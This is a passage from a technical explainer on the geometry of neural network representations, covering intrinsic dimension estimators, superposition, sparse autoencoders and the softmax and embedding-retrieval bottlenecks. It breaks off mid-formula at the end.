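Adding the product of the two switch positions as a third coordinate solves the problem. The product is 1 for the lit settings and −1 for the dark ones, so a horizontal plane at height zero separates them. The participation ratio rises from 2 to 3, although the product adds no information beyond the switch positions themselves.

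Suppose two dimmer switches have settings x and y, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. The points (x, y, xy) form a saddle-shaped surface. The surface needs three linear dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because xy is determined by x and y.

A ReLU can do something similar by bending. Two units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) turn a straight line into an L, with the positive half along one axis and the negative half along the other. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the participation ratio rises from 1 to 1.47, while the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. After the bend, a single straight cut can separate both ends of the line from its middle.

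The two-row layer from the lamp example works this way. Its linear step puts the four settings on a line, with those that light the lamp at the two ends. ReLU then bends the line in the middle, where the settings that leave the lamp dark are.

A classifier might therefore benefit from first using more dimensions to separate the classes, then dropping the directions it no longer needs. Yadav's measurements on 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs fit this idea. More accurate networks tended to have a higher participation ratio in the last layer (a correlation of 0.50). They also tended to reduce the ratio by a larger factor between the first layer and the last (a correlation of 0.65). Both can be true because the more accurate networks started with higher ratios.

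The final ratios can still be small. In 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the ratios ranged from 1.9 to 4.2, whereas complete neural collapse would give 9. The most accurate network had the highest ratio.

Yadav argues that the link between geometry and accuracy is causal, because adding noise to the activations changes the geometry and lowers accuracy. But noise also destroys information about the class, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two changes lowered accuracy.

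### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

The definition needs a radius that shrinks to zero, but with a finite sample a small enough ball contains no other points at all. Estimators therefore work with the distances between neighbours. TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, has three steps:

1. For each point, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
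2. Compute ln(r₂/r₁).
3. Average this over all points and take the reciprocal.

The method assumes that the points lie at random with an even density as far out as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball of half that radius has 1/2^d of the volume, so the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2^d. That is a half on a curve, a quarter on a surface and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. More generally, for any m of at least 1,

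P(r₂/r₁ ≥ m) = m^(−d)

from which it follows that ln(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d. An average of 0.5 means two dimensions, and an average of 0.05 means twenty. In high dimensions, the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

The maximum-likelihood estimator applies the same reasoning to k neighbours. For each point it computes

d = 1 / (average of ln(rₖ/rᵢ) over i = 1, …, k − 1)

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of a point lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other three and taking logarithms gives 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11. Their average is 0.385, and the estimated dimension is its reciprocal, 2.6. An estimate from one point is very noisy, so the usual procedure averages the reciprocals of the estimates over all points and then inverts that average. With two neighbours (k = 2), the method is the same as TwoNN.

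The estimated dimension depends on the scale of measurement. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, shows this with 20,000 points along a flat spiral, each moved slightly by random noise. When neighbours are closer together than the size of the noise, the estimate is 2, because the noise spreads the points in two dimensions. When the distance between neighbours is more than ten times the size of the noise, the estimate is 1. Doimo's own estimator, Gride, repeats the calculation with more distant pairs of neighbours, such as the second and fourth or the fourth and eighth, to show how the estimate changes with scale.

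Estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. For 32,000 points spread evenly in a 50-dimensional cube, Gride estimated 34 dimensions from the closest neighbours and 30 from the 16th and 32nd. Its estimate for a two-dimensional square was almost exact. Doimo attributes the error to points near the boundary, which make up a larger share in higher dimensions and have uneven density around them. Schulte and Rügamer find that for TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood method, the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension.

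Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of trained networks' representations are often much smaller than the number of coordinates. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated a dimension of 16 for a network that represents faces with 512 numbers, and 19 for one that represents general photographs with 512. They then trained another network to compress the vectors to those sizes. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. On a hard face-matching test, at a setting that accepts 0.1% of false matches, the share of true matches accepted fell from 71% to 60%.

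So 16 or 19 numbers held most of the useful information, but not all. The estimates of intrinsic dimension may have been too low. Even a correct estimate doesn't guarantee that so few coordinates are enough. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1, but any continuous map from it to a line sends some different points to the same place.

### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019 Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to a range of convolutional networks, image classifiers that apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. According to Doimo's summary, the estimated dimension often grew in the first layers and then fell, reaching its lowest value at the output. Cooper and colleagues say this growth lasted for roughly the first 70% of the layers.

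Doimo repeated the measurement on one of these networks, ResNet152, with 90,000 images instead of 3,500. The estimated dimension peaked at layer 34 of 153. The activations formed a single cluster at that layer. By layer 97, those for animals had separated from those for objects, and clusters for individual classes appeared around layer 140.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, a 2025 conference paper, Emily Cheng and colleagues interpret the layers with high estimates as the place where the model forms abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer followed their method, applying Gride to the last token's vector in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B for 10,000 Wikipedia passages. In all three models the estimate increased, especially in the early layers, and then declined slightly.

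However, a high estimate does not generally indicate abstraction. In ResNet152, the clusters that match human categories formed well after the peak. Doimo also studied Image GPT, a transformer that generates pictures, and found two peaks. In that model, neighbouring activations belonged to the same class of object in the middle of the network, where the estimate was at a minimum. To establish where a model represents abstract properties, we need evidence about those properties, such as results from probes or clustering.

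### Why intrinsic dimension can't rise

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They prove that a Lipschitz map can't raise the pointwise dimension. A map is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor.

The proof follows what happens to a small ball. Take a point x whose surrounding data have dimension d, so that a ball of radius ρ around it contains a share of about ρ^d. The map sends everything in this ball to within Lρ of f(x). A ball of radius r = Lρ around f(x) therefore contains at least the same share, (r/L)^d. If the output had dimension D, the ball would contain a share of about r^D. We need

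r^D ≥ (r/L)^d

for every small r. If D were larger than d, the left side would shrink faster than the right and the inequality would fail once r was small enough. The constant L, however large, makes no difference in the limit.

Almost every part of a standard network satisfies the Lipschitz condition, including linear layers, ReLU and its smooth variants, the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream, and the usual rescaling steps. Attention satisfies it on any bounded set of inputs, but not when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Hard selection, such as keeping only the few largest entries, can break the condition because it can make the output jump.

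The objection also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, say one for mugs and another for trees, because the theorem applies to each of them. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for single classes of photograph in several classifiers, the estimates still rose through the layers.

The intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero in every layer, as it is for the four settings of the staircase switches. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts can be listed, and so can the vectors that a layer computes from them. In a finite set of vectors, a small enough ball around one vector contains only that vector. Shrinking the ball further doesn't change the share of data inside it, so the formula gives zero. Schulte and Rügamer show that this result holds for prompts of any finite length.

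Strictly speaking, the same argument applies to stored photographs, because pixels take a finite number of values. Schulte and Rügamer treat this as a technical limit of recording, since light varies continuously and one view of a mug can turn smoothly into another. There is no similar continuous range of tokens between "cat" and "dog".

### What the estimates follow

If the estimates don't follow intrinsic dimension, their rise must come from the neighbour distances used to compute them. In the three language models, these distances grew from layer to layer, and in the early layers the nearest and the more distant neighbours moved away by similar amounts. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2. The ratio is 2, and TwoNN's formula gives an estimate of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4. If both distances grow by 8, they become 9 and 10, and the estimate rises to about 9.5. If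 both had been multiplied by 9 instead, the ratio and the estimate would have stayed the same.

Schulte and Rügamer tested several explanations for the growing distances. The width of the residual stream can't explain them, because it is 4,096 in every layer. The average angle between the vectors hardly changed either. The vectors did get longer, in step with the distances between them. But lengthening every vector by the same factor would leave the ratios between distances unchanged, so the estimate can rise only if the vectors also spread out differently.

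The entropy S of the eigenvalue shares matches the dimension estimates better. Its curve closely resembled theirs, rising steeply in the early layers and falling again in later ones. The resemblance also appeared in convolutional networks and in transformers that process images. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions. The matching curves support this but don't prove that one quantity determines the other, and the two can differ. For example, a large enough random sample from the ten-frequency curve would give a dimension estimate near 1 and an effective rank of 20.

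The XOR example makes the suggestion plausible. A network can add linear directions at any layer, by bending or multiplying, which can make classes easier to separate. The theorem rules out an increase in the number of independent ways to vary, but not an increase in effective rank.

### The reply from finite scale

A defender of the estimates could answer that they are meant to measure structure at the distances between neighbours in the sample, not in the limit of zero distance. At the scale of those distances, a Lipschitz layer can raise the apparent dimension.

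If 10,000 points are scattered at random on a ribbon of length 1 and width 0.000001, typical gaps along the ribbon are about a hundred times its width, so the estimators give a dimension of 1. A linear layer that multiplies the width by a million turns the ribbon into a square, and the estimate becomes 2. The layer is Lipschitz, and the true dimension was 2 throughout. The estimate changed because the layer enlarged differences across the width that had been too small to show up between neighbours.

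*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses a similar stretched manifold to explain why measured dimension can increase with depth, especially near the input. This initial rise is common but not universal. On the study's artificial data, which have a built-in hierarchy, the estimated dimension in deep convolutional networks fell steadily from layer to layer.

The reply also applies to the result of zero for language models. At the scale of their spacing, 10,000 activations can resemble a surface of some dimension, just as the finite set of dots in a printed photograph appears to fill a surface from reading distance. Doimo therefore treats scale as part of the measurement.

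This reply preserves the estimates as descriptions of a sample, but each estimate needs a stated scale and sample size. Comparing layers also becomes harder, because the distance between neighbours changes from one layer to the next. A rise in estimated dimension can mean that a layer has enlarged small differences, which may well be useful to later layers working with limited precision. The layer can't have created new independent ways for the input to vary, and calling the rise abstraction is even less justified.

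### A test with longitude and latitude

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension for photographs or text, so it is hard to tell how far off an estimate is. This is easier with location encoders, which are networks that turn a longitude and a latitude into a vector. They are typically trained to match places with pictures taken there. Every input is a point on the Earth's surface, so the vectors can have an intrinsic dimension of at most 2.

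Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, put the dimensions of such encoders at roughly 2 to 10. The table gives their estimates from 100,000 points on land, using the maximum-likelihood method with 20 neighbours and FisherS, an estimator based on angles:

| Encoder | Coordinates | Maximum likelihood | FisherS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatCLIP, coarse version | 256 | 1.96 | 5.00 |
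| SatCLIP, fine version | 256 | 2.03 | 8.08 |
| SINR | 256 | 2.19 | 3.19 |
| CSP-iNat | 256 | 3.37 | 0.92 |
| CSP-fMoW | 256 | 5.18 | 1.70 |
| TaxaBind | 512 | 9.44 | 3.33 |
| GeoCLIP | 512 | 11.21 | 7.68 |

The two methods rank the encoders differently. The fine SatCLIP has the highest FisherS value and nearly the lowest maximum-likelihood value. FisherS removes weak principal components, scales the rest to equal variance, and then checks how often two vectors point in similar directions, so it probably responds to the number of linear directions in use. The fine SatCLIP describes each location with shorter waves across the globe than the coarse version does, much as the ten-frequency curve adds faster oscillations to a circle. The shorter waves raised FisherS from 5 to 8 and left the maximum-likelihood estimate at 2.

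PCA gives a much larger count again. Rao and colleagues trained the coarse SatCLIP with vectors of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses nearest neighbours, was right for this encoder, at 1.96 or 1.97 each time. PCA was far off, needing 36, 46, 84 and 59 components respectively to hold 99% of the variance.

GeoCLIP's estimate of 11 is harder to explain. Rao and colleagues note that smooth, locally invertible maps preserve a dimension of 2, and they confirmed that the estimators behave well on such maps. When they passed coordinates through the waves used in SatCLIP and then through layers with random weights, the maximum-likelihood estimate stayed at about 2.2. They interpret higher values in trained encoders as a measure of information content. But a trained encoder computes its vector from longitude and latitude alone, so the vector can't vary in more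 than two independent ways.

The estimates are probably above 2 because the sampled points are too far apart. A hundred thousand points on the Earth's land are about 40 kilometres apart, and if an encoder's vector changes sharply over shorter distances, neighbouring points don't reveal the smooth surface that connects them. With random points over the whole globe, the maximum-likelihood estimate for the fine SatCLIP was 2.04 with five neighbours and 5.14 with 200, because a wider neighbourhood takes in more of the surface's bends. GeoCLIP gave 12.3 even with five neighbours, so its sample may be too sparse for any number of neighbours. Sampling one small region very densely would test this, and the estimate should fall towards 2 if this explanation is right.

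The estimate also depends on how the sample points are arranged. For the same coarse SatCLIP network, TwoNN gave 2.00 on random points over the globe but 44 on a Fibonacci lattice, which spaces points almost evenly. A point's two nearest neighbours on such a lattice are at nearly the same distance, and TwoNN gives a high estimate when the ratio of those distances is close to 1. Activations from real prompts or photographs don't form a lattice, but their uneven density can also distort the estimate, and the error is hard to detect because the true dimension is usually unknown.

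These estimates can still be useful even if they aren't literal counts of dimensions. Encoders with higher FisherS values tended to give better predictions of temperature, elevation and population density from their frozen vectors. When Rao and colleagues trained small networks on the vectors for such tasks, the networks that performed better had lower TwoNN estimates in their last hidden layer. They also mapped the maximum-likelihood estimate by location. For GeoCLIP, it was highest in the United States and western Europe, where most of the encoder's training photographs came from.

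## How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if it stores them along overlapping directions and only a few are active for any one input. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because an active feature adds a false signal to the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Superposition could be useful in a language model because there are far more topics, names and grammatical details than the few thousand dimensions of a residual stream, but any one passage involves only a small share of them.

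### Five features in a plane

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the idea with a very small autoencoder. Its input x lists the strengths of n features, and its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W turns the n strengths into a hidden vector of d numbers, where d is smaller than n. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying the hidden vector by Wᵀ takes its dot product with each of these directions, which gives one reading per feature. The vector b shifts the readings before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

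Suppose five features share a plane, and their directions, each of length 1, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. For directions two corners apart, it is −0.81. Before b and ReLU, the readings are:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
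| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each read 0.31. Setting every entry of b to −0.31 brings those two readings to zero, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. This also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69. Making all the directions about 20% longer and setting b to −0.45 instead brings feature 1 back to exactly 1 and keeps the others at zero. Two dimensions can then represent five features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

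The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. The readout is 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, but only 0.19 for each of the two features that are present, so any threshold low enough to detect features 1 and 3 also detects feature 2. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so the hidden vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.62. No decoder can distinguish the two cases if strengths can take any value, but a nonlinear decoder can if every strength is either 0 or 1, because feature 2 alone would then give a vector of length 1.

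Whether superposition reduces error therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 90% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. The pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.03. Giving two features a dimension each and guessing the average for the other three has an error of 0.14. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.5, while the error from storing only two features rises to 0.75. Elhage and colleagues saw the same switch in trained networks, which stored two of five features when the features were common and all five, as a pentagon, when they were rare. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) compares the resulting shapes to the effect of a repulsive force between directions.

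A layer in superposition can still leave features out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model on 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow versions stored more features than they had dimensions but left out the rest. Wider versions stored more, until the model was wide enough to store them all. That width is roughly proportional to E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number of features. Here, E ln(n/E) is about 265. When some features were more common than others, the model stored the more common ones first.

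### Recovering a sparse list

W has a null space, so it maps some different lists of feature strengths to the same vector. As with token embeddings, this does no harm if no two lists from real inputs differ by a vector in the null space, and sparsity can ensure that.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). But if at most two of the three colours can be present, salmon is ruled out and the point must represent dark red.

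Compressed sensing is the study of such problems. Its central result, from 2006, is that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store a list of m features exactly if at most k of them are active. One way to recover the list is to take, of all the lists that would produce the hidden vector, the one whose absolute strengths have the smallest sum. Dark red has a sum of 1/3 and salmon 7/3, so this method gives dark red. In the pentagon, it would wrongly give feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3, because two dimensions are too few for two active features out of five.

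This kind of recovery is a nonlinear search. The next layer of a network starts with something much simpler, a dot product.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions:

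h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its direction. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h lies within some tolerance ε of zᵢ. The reading is

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term should be close to zᵢ, and the sum is the interference.

If a layer only has to represent m features linearly, with at most k active at once, compressed sensing shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues prove that more are needed if the features must also be linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can read each one. If the probes have to work for every combination of up to k active features, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow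 exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with m but almost quadratically with k.

The upper bound uses random directions, each of which serves as its own probe. If every pair of directions has a dot product smaller than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε of interference to any reading. Keeping every dot product below μ takes a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/μ², which becomes k²(log m)/ε² when μ = ε/k. For a million features and a tolerance of ε = 0.5, this construction needs about 3,500 dimensions if four features can be active together, and about 14,000 if eight can.

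The proof of the lower bound uses a table of all the dot products bᵢ · aⱼ. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. Noga Alon proved that such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal if its rank is too low. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough subset of the features to show that each subset contains a pair that interferes. With so many interfering pairs, some probe must pick up interference of the same sign from at least k features. When those k features are active together, that probe's reading is off by more than ε.

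Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probes doesn't significantly improve the bound. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if a ReLU unit separates the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, a threshold on the plain dot product does too.

The k² requirement is for the worst case, and *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) calculates a more typical one. Interference from different features usually has different signs and largely cancels. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed in advance, about k log m dimensions are enough for all the readings to be accurate with high probability. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 1,200 dimensions for eight active features, instead of the worst-case 14,000. With 4,096 dimensions, the formula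 allows 26 active features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for the toy model with its ReLU. When features are active at random, d dimensions can handle on the order of d/log n active features. If the model has to identify the active features in every possible combination, the limit falls to the order of √d, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible.

### A feature's direction and its probe

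The formula for the reading requires each feature's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions of unrelated features don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other.

Suppose a plane stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), only 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", while the probe (0, 1) has 0 with "cat" and 1 with "happy". The two probes can therefore read the features exactly in any combination, even though neither probe points in the same direction as the feature it reads.

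Garg and colleagues construct extreme cases in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel to each other, all the probes are nearly parallel to each other, and each feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to its own probe. Every feature is still readable with about k² log m dimensions. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions is therefore not enough to show that the network confuses them.

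Separating two directions of length 1 that are 5 degrees apart requires probes about 11 times as long, which amplify any noise in the activation by the same factor. Garg and colleagues show that if directions and probes all have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each feature's direction is close to its own probe and nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, as in the familiar picture.

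### Why the Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula gave 8.4

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is often used to argue for superposition because it implies that a space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. But when *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) applied the lemma to Llama 2 7B, the estimate was far too low. The paper measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every two tokens and used the mean plus two standard deviations, 0.0645, as the tolerated overlap. For 4,096 dimensions, the lemma's formula then gives e^(4096 × 0.0645² / 8), or about 8.4 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Replacing the constant 8 with one fitted to random vectors raised the estimate only to 277.

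Neither number can be a limit, since 4,096 dimensions have room for 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is always enough, but a particular set of vectors may need fewer. The calculation also compares two different kinds of overlap. The lemma's bound on overlap holds for every pair of vectors, whereas some pairs of tokens exceed Guha's cutoff.

By Guha's measure, Llama 2's embeddings overlap about twice as much as random vectors would. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the cutoff for 32,000 random vectors would be about 0.031. The greater overlap would be expected if related tokens have similar vectors, and it doesn't support Guha's conclusion that training packs directions far more tightly than chance would.

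Guha also adjusted sets of up to 32,000 vectors to make their worst overlap as small as possible, and fitted a new formula to the results:

number of directions = d × e^(dε²/1.29)

With zero overlap, the formula correctly gives d. For Llama 2 it gives about two billion directions, while a version with more fitted constants gives 40 million. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the sets Guha tested, and the gap between them supports his warning that the absolute numbers are unreliable. They also only estimate how many directions could fit and don't measure how many the model uses.

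### When features occur together

Interference sometimes helps in the pentagon, although the bounds treat it as noise. When neighbours 1 and 2 are both active, each has a reading of 1.31 instead of 1, and every other reading is negative. Only pairs two corners apart fail. If we know which features tend to occur together, we can place them side by side.

Prieto and colleagues found this arrangement in toy autoencoders trained on text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage, and the model had to rebuild that list from a much shorter code. The direction for "Christmas" lined up with the directions for the months it appears with, so the presence of "December" strengthened the reading for "Christmas". When a passage just listed all twelve months, their interference almost cancelled out and did not trigger "Christmas".

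The model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the band members' surnames and other related words supplied much of the signal, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, ReLU and a negative b suppressed most of the false positives.

This kind of superposition is close to PCA, which also uses correlations to save dimensions. In a model with a code of 800 numbers, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a set standard. Another 4,073 words reached that standard only with a nonlinear decoder, so the same network used both mechanisms.

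A layer saves dimensions by relying on which features usually occur together. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a rare combination that a model might still need to represent. A layer that relies partly on "December" as evidence of "Christmas" is least reliable in unusual sentences.

### Undoing superposition with sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, it should be possible to find the directions by looking for a large dictionary that can rebuild many activations from a few entries each. A sparse autoencoder does this with a hidden layer much wider than its input. It approximates an activation x by

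x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + …

where c is a constant vector, the vectors uᵢ are the dictionary's directions, and each strength fᵢ is ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ). Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖u₁‖ + f₂‖u₂‖ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many or strong entries. The number λ sets the balance.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, but on average fewer than 300 were active on each token. Some entries had clear meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and to pictures of it, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Raising or lowering an entry's strength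 changed the chatbot's output in ways that fitted the entry's apparent meaning, which is stronger evidence for that meaning than a successful probe.

The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to check whether the dictionary captures what the model computes.

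Guha treats these millions of features as direct evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues are more careful and call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A dictionary's designer chooses its size, and one with millions of entries in a few thousand dimensions will have overlapping directions whatever the model does. Units that respond to several unrelated things don't prove superposition either, since they can arise even when a layer has at least as many units as features. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition itself as likely to carry over to real models, but the pentagons and other shapes as much less certain to.

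Later work has raised doubts about whether the dictionary entries are the model's own units. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Each entry also has two vectors, wᵢ for reading and uᵢ for rebuilding, and researchers have disagreed about which one is the true feature. Garg and colleagues' distinction between a feature's probe and its direction resolves this, because the two can differ.

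Vompa points out that a standard sparse autoencoder can only find features that are linearly accessible, because it computes each strength with one dot product, a constant and a ReLU. If a transformer uses several layers to untangle features that no single dot product can separate, the sparse autoencoder will miss or misread them. The number of active entries also suggests that real features don't fit the simplest model, in which features have equal strength and random directions. With a million such features, reading 300 active ones to within 0.5 would take about 46,000 dimensions by Vompa's formula, almost three times the width of the largest Llama 3. If the dictionary's readings are accurate, many of the features must be weak, or their directions must suit the combinations of features that occur.

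Some newer designs read the activation in several steps. One from 2025 finds the best-matching entry, subtracts its contribution, and looks for the next entry in what remains. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0), "happy" along (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (1, 0). Reading each feature along its own direction gives 1 for "cat" and a false 0.71 for "happy". If we subtract "cat" first, nothing remains, so the reading for "happy" is correctly 0. Vompa's version repeatedly corrects all the strengths at once and keeps only the largest.

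Interference also affects the connections between features in different layers. In the pentagon, a unit in the next layer that reads feature 2 also has a connection of strength 0.31 to feature 1, even if feature 1 is irrelevant to what the unit computes. Researchers tracing how a model handled one prompt can ignore connections from inactive features, but a map of the whole network includes every connection, useful or not. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

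### Limits that superposition can't remove

A language model ends with a linear map that takes the dot product of the final vector h with the output vector of each token in the vocabulary, giving one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose we write the logits for a large number of prompts into a table, with one row per prompt and one column per token. As with word2vec's dot products, the table's rank is at most d, the number of dimensions in the vectors. For Llama 2 7B, the table has 32,000 columns but a rank of at most 4,096. Converting the logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the correct log-probabilities form a table of rank higher than d + 1, the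 model can't reproduce them exactly, however good its earlier layers are, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

If five tokens have the pentagon's directions as their output vectors, some predictions become impossible, because the two vectors closest to any final vector are always neighbours. The model can make any single token the most probable, but it can never make tokens 1 and 3 the top two, even if the earlier layers have narrowed the next token down to those two. Such conflicts are harder to produce in thousands of dimensions, and a table of rank 4,096 may come very close to the correct one, so we can't tell from the rank alone how much accuracy a model loses.

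The same geometry limits a search engine that represents each text by one embedding. It scores each document by the dot product of its vector and the query's, and returns the highest-scoring documents. With five documents at the corners of the pentagon, only five of the ten possible pairs can be the top two. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), by Weller and colleagues, draws on work about sign-rank, the smallest rank of a table of numbers whose signs match a given table of yes-or-no answers. Here the table of answers would record which documents are relevant to which queries.

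A counting argument shows that, for any number of dimensions, a large enough collection contains sets of documents that no query can retrieve. The ranking of documents changes only when the query's vector crosses a boundary where two documents tie. For a fixed dimension, the number of regions between these boundaries grows as a power of the number of documents, while the number of possible sets doubles with each added document. With 1,024 dimensions, 20,000 documents are enough for some sets to be impossible to retrieve. But those sets may contain thousands of documents, and few searches need to return that many.

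Small sets are much easier in theory, because four dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from any number of documents. If document number t has the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴), then for any two documents a and b there is a query that gives document t the score −(t − a)²(t − b)², plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the score is zero for a and b and negative for all the others, so a and b rank first. But 16-bit numbers aren't precise enough for this with 1,000 documents, because the coordinates run up to a trillion and a and b may outscore the next document by only 1.

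Random vectors avoid that problem but need more dimensions. By the same calculation that gave the k² log m bound, about 500 dimensions are enough to retrieve any two of a million documents when the query is the sum of their vectors. A real embedding model has a harder task because it must compute the query's vector from its words, without knowing which documents are relevant. It also has to place documents on related subjects close together, so it can't spread them out at random.

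## Are concepts stored as directions, curves or separate points?

Language models appear to use all three. Many yes-or-no properties behave like single directions, a running count of characters lies on a curve, and the days of the week form a ring that behaves more like seven separate points. The difference matters when editing activations, because moving an activation in a straight line can take it off a curve, and moving it smoothly along a curve can take it through points that don't correspond to any value of the concept.

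### The linear representation hypothesis

The simplest account of superposition gives every feature one fixed direction. This idea is part of the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sum of vectors along a few of these lines. The paper disputes only the first claim.

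Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from linear probes, which have recovered people's birth years, the latitude and longitude of places, and the board state in a network trained on Othello moves. Steering, or pushing an activation along a direction, adds causal evidence, as with the refusal direction and Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary entries.

But a linear probe can succeed even when the activations don't lie on a line. Suppose a network stores a number as a position on a half circle, with angles from −90 to 90 degrees. A probe that reads only the height of each point, which is the sine of the angle, predicts the number with an R² of 0.986. (R² is the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.) Steering can also succeed when the activations lie on a gentle curve, because a small push along a straight line stays close to the curve.

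Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state a broader version of the hypothesis, in which an activation is

h = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

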